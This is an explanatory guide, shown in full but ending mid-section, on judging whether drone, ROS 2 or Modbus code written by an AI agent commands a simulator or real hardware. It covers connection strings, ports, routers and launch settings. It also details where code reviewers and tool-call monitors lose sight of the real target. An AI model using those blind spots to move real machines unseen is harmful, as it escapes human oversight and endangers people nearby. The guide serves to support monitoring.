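# How to tell whether robot and drone code written by an AI agent targets a simulator or real hardware

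## Why the same program can command a simulator or a real machine

A computer program can control a drone, a warehouse robot or a water pump. The program sends a command over a cable or a network to a small computer in or near the machine, which then turns a motor or opens a valve. AI agents now write and run some of these programs. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs commands and calls tools in a loop, with or without a person approving each step.

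Engineers usually try a new program first on a simulator, which imitates the machine and its surroundings in software, because a crash there wastes only time. So a lot of robot code never moves a real machine, whoever wrote it. But the code looks much the same either way. Someone who finds an agent's script that starts a quadcopter's motors and sends it up to ten metres usually can't tell from those commands whether a real aircraft will take off.

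### From a line of code to a motor

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server through which language models fly drones, and it shows most of the path a take-off order follows. The model only produces a request to use a tool, here "take off", and the program that hosts the model passes this request to the server. If the request passes a series of safety checks, the server calls the matching function in MAVSDK, a client library (ready-made code that turns a function call into a correctly formatted message).

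That message travels in MAVLink, the protocol that programs and ground stations (the operator's control software) use to command drones and read their state. It goes to the autopilot, the firmware that stabilises the vehicle and carries out commands. ArduPilot and PX4, the main open-source autopilots, both use MAVLink. The autopilot sends back an acknowledgement, then streams readings such as position, altitude and battery level.

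From here on, the autopilot keeps the aircraft level without the language model. It runs on the flight controller, a circuit board on the drone. It reads the motion sensors, works out how hard each motor should push, and sends those values to the electronics that drive the motors. Ramos Silva and Burke put the model's decisions on a timescale of seconds, while the stabilising loops on the board repeat hundreds of times a second.

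When the same order goes to a simulated drone, the autopilot still receives the message, acknowledges it and computes motor values. But the values go to a flight dynamics model, a program that calculates how an aircraft would move. ArduPilot's *Simulation* explains that this model returns position and velocity to the firmware, as sensors would on a real vehicle. The real and simulated routes differ only after the autopilot computes the motor values, and everything the agent wrote comes before that point.

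Ground-robot and factory systems use different components but connect them in the same order. ROS 2 is a framework in which robot programs exchange messages over named topics. A Python program uses the rclpy library to publish a forward speed on a topic, and a driver, the program that handles one piece of hardware, turns that speed into signals for the wheel motors. A simulator can subscribe to the same topic and move a modelled robot forward. The program often contains the topic's name but no address. A drone script by the GitHub user johncarl81, written for the older ROS 1, is similar. Its take-off function calls services to set the mode, arm the drone and take off, and only a prefix on the service names identifies the vehicle.

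In a factory or waterworks, the receiver is usually a PLC (programmable logic controller), the industrial computer that runs pumps, valves and conveyors. Many PLCs accept Modbus, a protocol for reading and writing a controller's registers and switches. Its usual form has no authentication. A Modbus client sends the PLC a request to set a switch to "on". The PLC's control program reads the switch on its next cycle and, if its logic allows, closes the relay that starts a pump. A software PLC on a laptop accepts the same request but doesn't start a pump.

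### Why simulators use the real protocol

Simulators share an interface with real machines because a test is a good guide to a flight only if the program tested is the program that will fly. PX4's *Simulation* recommends simulation as a quick and safe way to try changes before real flight. An operator can control the simulated vehicle much like a real one, from a ground station, a program or a handheld controller. Simulated PX4 connects to outside programs through its normal MAVLink module. One simulated camera also implements MAVLink's camera protocol, so PX4 connects to it just as it would to any other MAVLink camera. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* similarly describes a desktop PC as just another platform on which the autopilot can run.

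Ramos Silva and Burke tested their server in more than 1,000 simulated flights and used it, unmodified, to command three physical quadcopters.

The import lines and the calls to arm and take off carry almost no information about whether the program is commanding a simulator or a real machine. Exceptions include scripts that import a simulator's own control library or start the simulator themselves. Ramos Silva and Burke found that ArduPilot and PX4 return different identification numbers and accept different kinds of network connection, so code that accounts for these differences shows which autopilot its writer had in mind, but not whether that autopilot was attached to an aircraft.

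A short script makes the point. It uses pymavlink, a lower-level Python library for MAVLink, and flies an ArduPilot quadcopter:

```python
from pymavlink import mavutil

TARGET = "tcp:127.0.0.1:5760"    # simulated quadcopter
# TARGET = "/dev/ttyACM0"        # real quadcopter on a USB cable

drone = mavutil.mavlink_connection(TARGET)
drone.wait_heartbeat()
drone.set_mode("GUIDED")

def send(command, p1=0, p2=0, p7=0):
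    drone.mav.command_long_send(
        drone.target_system, drone.target_component,
        command, 0, p1, p2, 0, 0, 0, 0, p7)

send(mavutil.mavlink.MAV_CMD_COMPONENT_ARM_DISARM, p1=1)
drone.motors_armed_wait()
send(mavutil.mavlink.MAV_CMD_NAV_TAKEOFF, p7=10)
```

The script opens a link and waits for a heartbeat, the message that every MAVLink system sends about once a second to show that it is present. It then switches the vehicle to Guided mode, which lets a program control the vehicle's position and speed, according to ArduPilot's *Copter Commands in Guided Mode*. Next, it arms the vehicle, which allows the motors to run. ArduPilot's *Arming and Disarming* explains that setting the first parameter (p1) to 1 arms the vehicle, and leaving the second (p2) at 0 keeps the autopilot's safety checks on. Finally, the script commands a climb to ten metres. DroneKit's *Taking Off*, from the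 documentation of another Python drone library, also recommends checking that the vehicle is able to arm before arming it, and waiting after takeoff until it reaches its height.

Only the TARGET line differs between the two quadcopters. Its value is the connection string, which specifies where the program's target is. MAVLink's documentation lists simulator addresses and USB or serial device paths as values for the same function. Some serial links also need a speed setting, so two values may change. The drone tutorial *First Project* includes a code comment instructing beginners to change the address parameter to connect to either the real drone or the simulated one.

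Sometimes the code is identical for a simulated drone and a real one. The take-off program in MAVSDK's *Example* connects to an address that the user types as an argument at launch, so the same file can fly either drone.

### Six kinds of target

Between a program on a laptop and a drone in the air there are several arrangements, and engineers move back and forth among them.

1. Pure software simulation contains no autopilot firmware. A physics program moves a modelled machine directly, or a small stand-in program returns plausible replies.
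2. Software-in-the-loop simulation (SITL) uses the real autopilot code, compiled to run on an ordinary computer against simulated physics and sensors. It needs no drone parts.
3. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation (HITL) uses a real flight controller, which runs its firmware while an external simulator supplies the sensor data. In the version that PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* describes, the simulator usually connects to the board by USB, and the board starts none of its real sensors.
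4. Simulation on the flight controller puts both the autopilot and the physics model on the real board, with no outside simulator. ArduPilot's name for this is Simulation on Hardware, and PX4's is SIH.
5. Bench hardware is a real machine on a workbench, with real sensors, and usually with the propellers off or the wheels clear of the floor. Its motors may still turn.
6. Live hardware is any target with at least one actuator that the commands can move. An actuator is a part that moves or switches something: a motor, servo, relay or valve.

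The last two overlap, because a motor spinning on a bench without its propeller is live. A rig that mixes real and simulated parts can also be live. For example, ArduPilot's *Simulation on Hardware* has a setting that lets a simulated flight move real servos.

The list is not a clean ranking of either realism or danger. Paparazzi UAV's *Hardware in the Loop*, from another autopilot project, calls HITL the closest thing to flying without flying. PX4's *Hardware Simulation* says that simulation on a real board exercises more of the flight code than SITL does, but PX4's HITL instructions say that SITL executes more of the standard system code. Whichever is right, the amount of code a mode runs doesn't determine whether a propeller can turn.

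### What the code names, what answers, what can move

"Is it real?" is too coarse a question for these cases. It breaks into three:

- What target does the code name?
- What actually answers?
- Can anything move?

Files and launch commands help show which target the code names. Identifying what actually responds requires evidence from the running system, because the same address can connect to a simulator one day and a real machine another. Whether anything can move depends on wiring, power and output settings, many of which never appear in the agent's code.

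The address a script connects to may not show whether it will reach real hardware, and reaching real hardware doesn't always mean that anything will move. PX4's *SIH on Flight Controller Hardware* gives an example of an ordinary set-up in which a flight controller is connected by USB and MAVProxy acts as a telemetry router, forwarding the controller's messages to addresses on the same computer. An agent's script that connects to one of those addresses appears to target a local simulator, but it is communicating with a real circuit board. By default nothing moves, because the board is flying a simulated aircraft and PX4 leaves the motor-output driver off until someone starts it by hand.

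Conversely, code that contains another machine's network address, as it might for a real drone, may be connecting to a simulator. PX4's developers describe running the simulator on one computer and connecting to it from another, for instance to test a drone application on the small computer that the aircraft will later carry.

A simulator and a real machine can also send the same replies. MAVLink defines the armed flag to mean that a vehicle's motors are running or can start. A simulated quadcopter, which has no physical motors, sets the same flag before it takes off.

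### Who is looking, and what they can see

The engineer who approves an agent's work, the company that supplies the agent, and the staff who guard a plant's network all need to know whether the agent's code targets a simulator or real hardware, but they see different evidence.

A code reviewer can see the imports, the commands, any default address and perhaps the configuration, but not the arguments typed at launch or what hardware is connected when the program runs.

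Someone monitoring tool calls sees the agent's commands and their results, which may include the launch command, the connection string and the vehicle's printed replies. Ramos Silva and Burke's server records every tool call in an append-only log, which is about the best record this kind of monitoring can provide. Even that record can be incomplete. If a server is already connected to the vehicle, a take-off call can contain little more than a height. If a script runs for an hour and prints nothing, the monitor sees only the command and an exit code.

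MAVLink doesn't guarantee that messages will arrive. ArduPilot's *MAVLink Basics* warns that ground stations and onboard computers must often check the vehicle's state to find out whether it carried out a command. Careful programs therefore read a lot of data back from the target, and some of it ends up in the tool results.

In the older version of MAVLink, each packet a network observer sees has a start marker, a length, a sequence number, the sender's system and component numbers, a message number, the contents and a checksum. None of the fields around the contents shows whether the sender is simulated or real, so any evidence must be in the contents. The observer may also see no packets at all, because traffic between a program and a simulator on the same computer never reaches the wider network, and neither do commands sent to a real drone over a USB cable.

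People in all these positions can make two errors. One is raising a false alarm over simulator work. An automated job in Ramos Silva and Burke's project runs more than a hundred tests against a simulated quadcopter every night. A monitor that raised an alert at each arming command would overwhelm its readers within a week, and they would probably stop reading the alerts. The other error is missing a move to hardware. This can happen when an agent works against a simulator for weeks, everyone gets used to seeing take-off commands, and then the address changes or someone connects a real vehicle at the old address. False alarms take up people's attention, but a missed move can injure someone standing next to the machine, so it is reasonable to accept a fair number of false alarms when the machine is large or people work close to it.

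## Addresses, ports and device paths in drone code

In the short take-off script, only the TARGET line differed between the simulated quadcopter and the real one, so the connection string is the first thing to look for in drone code. Some strings are good evidence of a physical link, but the most common kind, an address on the same computer, is very weak evidence because engineers use it for both simulators and real aircraft.

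### How the libraries read a connection string

A network connection string contains an address, which identifies a computer, and usually a port, a number that identifies one program's link on that computer. The address 127.0.0.1, or localhost, always means the computer the program is running on. Many strings also name a transport, such as TCP or UDP. TCP sets up a connection between two programs before sending data, while UDP sends separate packets with no set-up.

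One program has to be waiting when the other makes contact. A program that listens opens a port on its own computer and accepts what arrives there. A program that connects out sends the first packet to an address it already has. The two main libraries write these choices slightly differently:

| What the program does | pymavlink | MAVSDK |
|---|---|---|
| Listens on UDP | `udpin:address:port` or `udp:address:port` | `udpin://address:port` |
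| Connects out on UDP | `udpout:address:port` | `udpout://address:port` |
| Listens on TCP | `tcpin:address:port` | `tcpin://address:port` |
| Connects out on TCP | `tcp:address:port` | `tcpout://address:port` |
| Opens a serial port | the device path, with the speed as a separate argument | `serial://path:speed` |

The pymavlink forms come from MAVLink's documentation and the others from MAVSDK's *Connecting to Systems (Vehicles)*. DroneKit uses pymavlink underneath, and its *Connecting to a Vehicle* lists strings in the same style. In the pymavlink column, a plain `tcp` connects out, but a plain `udp` listens unless the call also contains `input=False`, which makes it connect out. A reviewer therefore needs to see the whole call, not just the string.

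When a connection string has no transport prefix, pymavlink first checks whether it is a serial port or a file, and otherwise treats it as UDP. Both `127.0.0.1:14550` and `127.0.0.1:5760` therefore open UDP listeners, so a script that omits the `tcp:` prefix won't reach a simulator listening on TCP port 5760. If the string is a file name, the program may be replaying a telemetry log without connecting to a real or simulated vehicle.

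A string that connects out gives the address of the computer at the far end, but a listening string identifies only the program's own end. In one of MAVSDK's examples, `udpin://192.168.1.42:14540`, 192.168.1.42 is the program's own Wi-Fi address, which a reviewer could easily mistake for the drone's. A program listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts packets from every network the computer is on, so it will respond to a simulator on the same laptop, a simulator on another computer or a real drone, depending on which one is sending.

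A MAVSDK program can also watch several ports at once. The library adds every vehicle it detects to a list, and the sample code takes the first entry. A script that opens both a simulator port and a serial port and takes the first entry will probably command whichever vehicle MAVSDK detects first.

### The usual ports and where they come from

MAVLink doesn't define port numbers, but simulators and ground stations have settled on a few. A physical flight controller has numbered serial ports for a USB cable, telemetry radios and GPS receivers, and ArduPilot's simulator provides substitutes for them. According to ArduPilot's *UARTs and the Console*, TCP port 5760 replaces the first serial port, the one for USB, by default. Ports 5762 and 5763 replace the next two serial ports, and simulated GPS receivers use the two serial ports after those.

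With PX4, ground stations listen for a vehicle on UDP port 14550, and programs that command a vehicle listen on 14540. According to PX4's simulation guide, additional simulated vehicles use ports 14541 to 14549 in order, and any after that share 14549.

The simulator listens on TCP port 4560 for PX4 to connect, then sends it sensor readings and receives motor values. A real aircraft gets its readings from sensors on the board, so it doesn't need this link. Port 4560 is therefore one of the best network clues to simulation, though it seldom appears in the script that flies the drone and is more likely to be in a launch command, a settings file or a list of open connections. When engineers run several copies of the simulator, PX4 adds one to the port number for each additional copy. The absence of port 4560 is little evidence of real hardware, because the current version of Gazebo, a widely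 used 3D simulator, exchanges data with PX4 through its own interface.

In ArduPilot's *Using SITL with AirSim*, a settings file for AirSim, another 3D simulator, assigns UDP ports 9002 and 9003 to the link between the flight model and the autopilot.

Serial connection strings name a device instead of an address. On Linux, the device path depends on how the cable connects to the computer. Each grade in the table is for one clue on its own, assuming the line containing it runs.

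| Clue | Usual role | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| TCP 5760, 5762, 5763 | Substitutes for the serial ports of a simulated ArduPilot vehicle | Simulation, moderately; some routers and Wi-Fi bridges also use 5760 |
| UDP 14550 | Ground stations listen here for any vehicle | Very little either way |
| UDP 14540 to 14549 | Programs that command PX4 listen here | Simulation, weakly; more if the code uses several in sequence |
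| TCP 4560 and up | A simulator exchanges sensor and motor values with PX4 | Simulation, strongly |
| UDP 9002 and 9003 | AirSim exchanges the same kind of data with ArduPilot | Simulation, strongly if the settings also name AirSim |
| `/dev/ttyACM0`; `/dev/cu.usbmodem1` on a Mac | A flight controller's own USB socket | A physical link, strongly |
| `/dev/ttyUSB0` | A USB-to-serial adapter or telemetry radio | A physical link, strongly |
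| `/dev/ttyAMA0` or `/dev/serial0` | The serial pins of a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer | A physical link, strongly; the program may be running on the vehicle |
| `/dev/serial/by-id/...` | A Linux path that includes the adapter's make and identifier | A physical link, strongly; it may also identify the adapter |
| `COM3`, `COM14` | A serial port on Windows | A physical link, strongly when a speed accompanies it |

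The speed, or baud rate, of a serial link is supporting evidence. Both ends must use the same rate, and DroneKit warns that a wrong value can make the connection time out. Telemetry radios commonly use 57600. PX4's *Raspberry Pi Companion with Pixhawk* also uses that rate for a wired link to a Pixhawk, a common family of flight controllers, while ArduPilot's *Communicating with Raspberry Pi via MAVLink* sets the same kind of link to 921600. A network connection doesn't need a baud rate, so a device path with a matching rate suggests that someone has configured a real port. But a baud rate alone shows little, because a program can pass one in every call and never use it.

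A device name can also identify the board or adapter. PX4's *Using a Companion Computer with Pixhawk Controllers* recommends a Linux rule that recognises the board by its USB vendor and product numbers and gives it a fixed name, such as `/dev/ttyPixhawk`. Someone who writes that rule probably has the board. MAVSDK's example of a `by-id` path has a row of X's in place of the adapter's identifier. If an agent's script still contains the X's, the agent copied the path from the documentation, and that line can't have opened a real adapter.

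Even a correct serial path shows only that there is a physical port. The device on it might be an Arduino hobby board, or a flight controller running one of the on-board simulations from the previous section. The path also doesn't show whether the device is connected to wheels or propellers.

### Commands that start a simulator

A launch command is usually better evidence than an address. For ArduPilot, the command is most often `sim_vehicle.py`. According to ArduPilot's *Using SITL*, this script builds the desktop version of the autopilot, loads a flight model, starts the simulation and then starts MAVProxy. PX4's usual command is `make px4_sitl` followed by a simulator and a vehicle, as in `make px4_sitl gz_x500` for a quadcopter in Gazebo. If the last part begins with `none`, PX4 still runs on an ordinary computer but starts without a simulator so that users can attach their own.

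Searching logs for only those two commands will miss simulators started in other ways, so a missing launch command is poor evidence of real hardware. PX4 version 1.18 can start a simulated vehicle with a single Docker command (Docker runs software packaged in containers), which can be recognized by the image name `px4io/px4-sitl`. A Python script can also start a simulator by calling `dronekit_sitl.start_default()`, as DroneKit's quick-start script does before connecting to `tcp:127.0.0.1:5760`. The ground station Mission Planner has its own simulation feature, which someone can start without typing a command.

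Settings that only a simulator can use also help identify code that targets one. For example, the environment variable `PX4_SIM_SPEED_FACTOR` makes simulated time run faster or slower than real time.

These commands show that someone tried to start a simulator, but not that the agent's program connected to it. The build may have failed, the simulator may have stopped before the program ran, or it may be on a different computer. The reader has to check that the simulator's output address matches the program's connection string and that both were active at the same time. A serial path after `uart:` in a `sim_vehicle.py` command attaches a real device, such as a GPS receiver, to the simulator, so it doesn't mean that flight commands go to a real drone.

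### Telemetry routers, and why localhost proves little

Many drones carry a companion computer, a small computer that runs cameras, navigation or an agent's program alongside the flight controller. Several of these programs may need the flight controller's data, but a serial link typically serves only one. According to the documentation for mavlink-mcp, a Python package that lets language-model agents fly ArduPilot vehicles, a second program on the same endpoint will connect but never receive a heartbeat. Each TCP port on ArduPilot's simulator also serves only one program.

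The usual remedy is a telemetry router, like the one in the previous section that made a real board reachable at a local address. The router opens the serial port, copies each message to one or more network addresses, and passes commands from those addresses back to the serial port.

This arrangement is common. *MAVLink routing on Companion Computers*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, compares several ways to set it up, including MAVProxy, the lighter mavlink-router and general Linux tools that put a serial port on a network. In *mavlink-router v3 released*, another thread there, a user runs mavlink-router on a Raspberry Pi Zero with the Pi's serial port, `/dev/ttyAMA0`, as the source. It sends a copy of the messages to port 14550 on another machine and to the same port on 127.0.0.1, the Pi itself.

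TCP port 5760 isn't a reliable sign of a simulator either. The sample configuration for mavrouter, a smaller router, connects that port to `/dev/ttyACM0`. With that configuration, an agent that uses `tcp:127.0.0.1:5760`, the string DroneKit's table lists for a simulator, would reach a physical board.

The router also doesn't have to appear in the agent's session. ArduPilot's Raspberry Pi instructions include running MAVProxy as a background service, which can start when the computer boots. With mavlink-router, the serial device is listed in `/etc/mavlink-router/main.conf`, under a heading that begins with `UartEndpoint`. A monitor that reads only the agent's commands would not see that entry, and the agent might not either unless it looked for it. A MAVSDK program can also act as the router, because the library can forward messages between a UDP port and a serial port when the code turns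 on forwarding for both.

A router command doesn't prove that the code targets hardware, though, because the router may be getting its messages from a simulator. The forum post on companion computers gives a MAVProxy example whose source is `--master=tcp:localhost:5762`, and 5762 is one of ArduPilot's simulator ports. If the source is another network address, the reader has to keep tracing the connection back to a simulator or a device.

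mavlink-mcp treats the connection string as no evidence at all. It refuses to fly until the vehicle has sent a message that only ArduPilot's simulator sends, or until the operator starts the server with `--allow-real-vehicle`. Its documentation names the reason, a real flight controller that mavlink-router has made available at 127.0.0.1. (One line in its options table still describes the flag as being for non-local connections, which doesn't fit the rest.) The package's author had not yet flown it on real hardware, so the check is a considered design choice and not a lesson from an accident. It's a sensible one all the same.

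The computer a program runs on is often better evidence of its target than a localhost address. In a cloud container without USB devices, a localhost address most likely leads to a simulator, although a tunnel could forward the connection elsewhere. On a Raspberry Pi whose serial pins connect to a flight controller, the same address more likely leads to that controller.

### Simulators on other machines and drones on Wi-Fi

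An address on another computer often leads to a simulator, even though it looks more like a real vehicle's address. PX4's simulator keeps its traffic on its own machine by default, so that it doesn't flood the network or interfere with other simulations. PX4's documentation lists several ways to send that traffic to other machines, including a router, a broadcast to the whole network, a stream to a specific address, and an SSH tunnel (an encrypted link between computers), which can reach a simulator on a different network. In ArduPilot, typing `output add 192.168.14.82:14550` in MAVProxy sends the simulated drone's messages to that machine, and the receiving program can then command the simulator.

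A real drone can also use the ports that people associate with simulation. ArduPilot's *DroneBridge for ESP32* describes a small Wi-Fi circuit that plugs into a flight controller's serial port and makes the vehicle available on UDP port 14550 and TCP port 5760. ArduPilot's *CUAV PW-Link* describes a similar radio that also uses port 14550 and has the default address 192.168.4.1. Code on a laptop that connects this way contains no serial path, because the only serial cable is inside the aircraft.

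A program can sometimes connect to a real drone without knowing its address. According to PX4's *WiFi Telemetry Radio*, a vehicle on Wi-Fi broadcasts its heartbeat to port 14550 until a ground station answers. A program already listening on that port, perhaps still running after a simulation, can connect to a real drone when the laptop joins the drone's network, without any change to the code.

Port 14540 is also ambiguous. MAVLink's table lists it for simulators, but PX4's Ethernet instructions give it as the normal port for a companion computer on a real flight controller. Their MAVSDK example connects to `udp://10.41.10.2:14540`, using the board's default fallback address. An older PX4 guide to DroneKit uses `127.0.0.1:14540` and describes it as a port on either a drone or a simulation.

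A few addresses are stronger evidence than the port beside them. Both 10.41.10.2 and 192.168.4.1 are factory defaults of equipment that engineers attach to vehicles, so either one suggests real hardware. An ordinary office address such as 192.168.1.110 is weak evidence either way, so the reader needs to find out what is at that address.

### Addresses that arrive at launch

The source code may contain no target, or one that the program never uses. The MAVSDK take-off example in the previous section takes its address from the command line, as in `build/takeoff_and_land udpin://0.0.0.0:14540`. If that argument is a serial address instead, the same compiled program connects over a serial cable.

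DroneKit's *Running the Examples* explains that each example program starts a simulator and connects to it unless the user adds `--connect` and an address. For a Solo, a ready-made quadcopter, that address is `udpin:0.0.0.0:14550`. The page also tells readers to take the propellers off before testing on a real vehicle indoors. A reviewer who opened only the Python file would see the code that starts a simulator, but could miss the argument that skips it and wrongly conclude that the program runs only in simulation.

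An agent's tools can hide the address further from view. mavlink-mcp accepts one from four places:

- a built-in default, `tcp:127.0.0.1:5760`
- a settings file
- an environment variable, `MAVLINK_MCP_CONN`
- a command-line flag, `--conn`

The flag and the variable both override the settings file. If the operator started the server with `--conn serial:/dev/ttyACM0:57600`, the server uses that serial port even if the file names a simulator. The flag may be in the configuration of the program that starts the server and hosts the language model. In that case, the agent asks for a take-off without handling the address.

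A default address is still a sign of what the author expected. If the launch command and environment are available and neither overrides the default, the program used that address. Otherwise, the default is only a guess at the address used in that run.

### One address, three readings

Suppose an agent's script contains this line, followed by commands to arm and take off:

```python
drone = mavutil.mavlink_connection("127.0.0.1:14550")
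```

The line opens a UDP listener on the agent's own computer, on the port that ground stations use. ArduPilot's simulator often sends messages there, and so do routers attached to real vehicles. Because simulator work is so common, the line might slightly suggest simulation, but it can't support a firm answer on its own.

Now suppose that the shell history on the same computer includes this command, a minute before the script ran:

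```
sim_vehicle.py -v ArduCopter --console --map
```

The command starts a simulated quadcopter and MAVProxy. ArduPilot shows MAVProxy with two outputs on the same computer, 127.0.0.1:14550 and 127.0.0.1:14551, and the first matches the address in the script. We can now trace the whole route from the script through MAVProxy to the simulated autopilot. If the simulator was still running when the script connected, and nothing else was sending to port 14550, the script very likely targeted the simulator.

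Replace the launch command with one from ArduPilot's *Telemetry Forwarding*:

```
mavproxy.py --master=/dev/ttyACM0 --baudrate 115200 --out 127.0.0.1:14550
```

Here `--master` specifies the source and `--out` the destination. The script is unchanged, but its messages now go through MAVProxy to a device on a USB cable. This strongly suggests that a physical flight controller will receive the take-off order. It is still unclear whether the board has working motors or is flying a simulated aircraft.

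ArduPilot also gives a shorter form, `mavproxy.py --out 127.0.0.1:14550`, in which MAVProxy finds the autopilot by itself. The instructions use this command to connect to a real vehicle even though it contains no device path, so a reader who looks only at paths would misclassify it.

If both commands are running on one computer, two vehicles are sending heartbeats to port 14550. According to MAVLink, pymavlink doesn't properly handle several systems on one port. The script takes its target from the first heartbeat it receives, so which quadcopter it addresses may depend on timing. Both may even have system number 1, the usual number for a vehicle. Until someone stops one of the two commands, it's safest to assume that the take-off order can reach the real board.

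## Launch settings and controller addresses in ROS 2 and Modbus code

A MAVLink script has to open a link, so it contains a connection string or receives one at launch. A ROS 2 program usually has neither. This Python node (a node is one program in a ROS 2 system) tells a wheeled robot to drive forward at half a metre per second:

```python
import rclpy
from rclpy.node import Node
from geometry_msgs.msg import TwistStamped

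class Forward(Node):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__("forward")
        self.pub = self.create_publisher(TwistStamped, "/cmd_vel", 10)
        self.create_timer(0.1, self.tick)

    def tick(self):
        msg = TwistStamped()
        msg.header.stamp = self.get_clock().now().to_msg()
        msg.twist.linear.x = 0.5
        self.pub.publish(msg)

rclpy.init()
rclpy.spin(Forward())
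```

The file shows only that its author expects something to be listening on `/cmd_vel`. Examples in the documentation of ros2_control, a framework that connects robot controllers to hardware, publish the same type of message on the same topic to drive simulated robots in Gazebo.

ROS 2 normally delivers messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a system in which programs on a network find each other automatically. To exchange messages, a publisher and subscriber need the same topic, message type and domain number, plus compatible delivery settings. The domain is 0 unless someone sets the environment variable `ROS_DOMAIN_ID`. By default, programs can find each other across the local network, not just on the same computer. If a simulator on a laptop and a robot on the same Wi-Fi both subscribe to `/cmd_vel` in domain 0, both can receive a command to drive forward.

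The evidence is therefore outside the node, in three places. Launch files start a group of programs and pass them settings. The robot description, an XML file, lists the robot's joints and often names the software that drives them. Parameters are named settings that each node holds while it runs.

### Simulated time and the /clock topic

Every ROS 2 node has a parameter called `use_sim_time`. It is false by default, so the node takes the time from the computer. When it is true, the node subscribes to the `/clock` topic and uses the time published there. Simulators need this because simulated time can pause or run at a different speed from real time. NVIDIA's *ROS 2 Clock* demonstrates this with RViz, the standard ROS viewer. Once the user sets the parameter to true, RViz shows a time of 0 until someone presses Play in the simulator.

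A launch file or the command line can set `use_sim_time`, and `ros2 param set` can change it on a running node. For the node above, `ros2 param get /forward use_sim_time` prints the current value, which is better evidence than the launch file.

A true `use_sim_time` value and an active `/clock` topic suggest that the node isn't working from live sensor data, but they don't prove that there is a simulator. According to an older ROS wiki page, the program that publishes `/clock` is usually a simulator or a tool that plays back logs. TIER IV's *sim time* gives an example of playback. Its launch file sets `use_sim_time` to true and turns off the nodes that normally produce data. `ros2 bag play`, with the options `--clock -r 0.2`, then replays a recording at a fifth of its original speed.

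A recording can't respond to commands, so velocities published by the program under test during a replay have no effect unless another program subscribes to them. A robot's driver running on the same network could be subscribed, and the robot would then move in response to old sensor data. The command `ros2 topic info /cmd_vel --verbose` lists the subscribers, so it is worth running even when the clock is clearly simulated.

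A false value is weak evidence of hardware because false is the default and several kinds of simulation run on ordinary time. In *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, Chen, Der and colleagues used the parameter as one marker of simulation in an internet survey, and labelled systems without such markers only "likely" physical.

Timestamps have the same weakness. A driving simulator documented by TIER IV can start its clock at the computer's current time, which gives its messages a normal date. The Gazebo bridge has an option, `override_timestamps_with_wall_time`, that puts real time on simulated data for outside systems that need it. Timestamps that start near zero suggest simulation, although some real boards also count from zero when they power on.

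Engineers sometimes leave `use_sim_time` set to true on a real robot by mistake. If nothing publishes `/clock`, the node's time stays at zero and the timer in `forward.py` never fires, so the program appears to run but sends no commands.

### The Gazebo bridge

Gazebo has its own message system, so ROS 2 projects often run `ros_gz_bridge` to copy messages between the two. ROS gives this command for the clock:

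```
ros2 run ros_gz_bridge parameter_bridge /clock@rosgraph_msgs/msg/Clock[gz.msgs.Clock
```

The topic comes first, then the ROS message type and the Gazebo type. The `[` means that messages go only from Gazebo to ROS, and a `]` in the same position reverses the direction. A bridge that carries `/cmd_vel` to Gazebo is better evidence of a simulator target than one that carries the clock, because it shows that movement commands go to a simulated robot.

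Bridge settings may also be in a launch file or a separate file in YAML (a plain-text settings format), where a search for `gz_type_name` will find them. A launch-file example from Gazebo also renames the topic on the ROS side, so the reader may have to match two names. A Gazebo robot that uses ros2_control can receive motor commands without a bridge, so the lack of a bridge for them is only weak evidence against a simulator.

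An installed copy of Gazebo is not evidence that code targets a simulator. The desktop package for Lyrical Luth, a ROS 2 release announced in *ROS News for the Week of May 18th, 2026* (2026), installs Gazebo automatically, according to Automatic Addison's *How to Install ROS 2 Lyrical*. A robot's onboard computer could therefore have the simulator even if nobody chose to install it.

### The hardware plugin in the robot description

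For a robot that uses ros2_control, the most useful line is usually the one that names its hardware plugin. The plugin is the code that receives joint commands from the controllers and passes them on.

| Plugin | What happens to a joint command | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| `gz_ros2_control/GazeboSimSystem` | It moves a joint in a Gazebo model | Simulation, strongly |
| `mock_components/GenericSystem` | It comes back as the joint's reported state | No physical movement of those joints, strongly |
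| A manufacturer's plugin, such as `ur_robot_driver/URPositionHardwareInterface` | It goes to the robot's controller | A real robot, or the manufacturer's simulator |

ros2_control's *Mock Components* describes the mock plugin as a way to test the software "piping" without the hardware. A program that orders a joint to 1.2 radians reads back 1.2 radians, by default with no physics in between. Another setting, `disable_commands`, stops the feedback to imitate a faulty connection, so a joint that seems stuck may also be a mock.

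Plugin names vary. ros2_control includes a custom Gazebo plugin called `GazeboCustomSimSystem`, and older projects use `gazebo_ros2_control/GazeboSystem` or `fake_components/GenericSystem`. An unfamiliar name is not evidence of real hardware until someone has checked the package it comes from.

Many projects generate the robot description with xacro, a tool that fills in values and includes or leaves out parts of an XML file. UNL Lunabotics' *ROS2 Control with Xacro*, a university team's guide, loads the real robot's control block only when an argument called `sim_mode` is false. A similar file for a small rover could look like this, with a made-up driver name and the joints left out:

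```xml
<ros2_control name="Wheels" type="system">
  <hardware>
    <xacro:if value="$(arg sim_mode)">
      <plugin>gz_ros2_control/GazeboSimSystem</plugin>
    </xacro:if>
    <xacro:unless value="$(arg sim_mode)">
      <plugin>rover_driver/WheelMotors</plugin>
      <param name="device">/dev/ttyUSB0</param>
    </xacro:unless>
  </hardware>
</ros2_control>
```

Suppose an agent runs `python3 forward.py`, the node from the start of this section, and one of these commands started the rest of the system:

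```
ros2 launch rover bringup.launch.py sim_mode:=true
ros2 launch rover bringup.launch.py sim_mode:=false
```

With the first command, the velocity goes to a Gazebo model, but with the second, the wheel driver opens a serial port and the rover probably drives off. The agent's file and its own command are the same in both cases, so if a colleague launched the system earlier in another window, you can't tell from the agent's log which case applies.

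If the launch command doesn't set `sim_mode`, the launch file's default applies. Checking the running system is more reliable than searching the source for "Gazebo", since the xacro file contains both plugins whichever one runs. `ros2 control list_hardware_components` prints the plugin that ros2_control loaded, and the `/robot_description` topic usually carries the description after xacro has resolved the conditions. For the rover, a loaded `rover_driver/WheelMotors` plugin would be strong evidence of a link to physical hardware, though the wheels could still be off the floor.

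### Robot arms and their simulators

Code that uses a manufacturer's plugin doesn't necessarily target a real robot. For Universal Robots arms, ROS's *Startup the driver* gives an example that runs `ur_control.launch.py` with `ur_type:=ur5e` for the model and `robot_ip:=192.168.56.101` for the network address.

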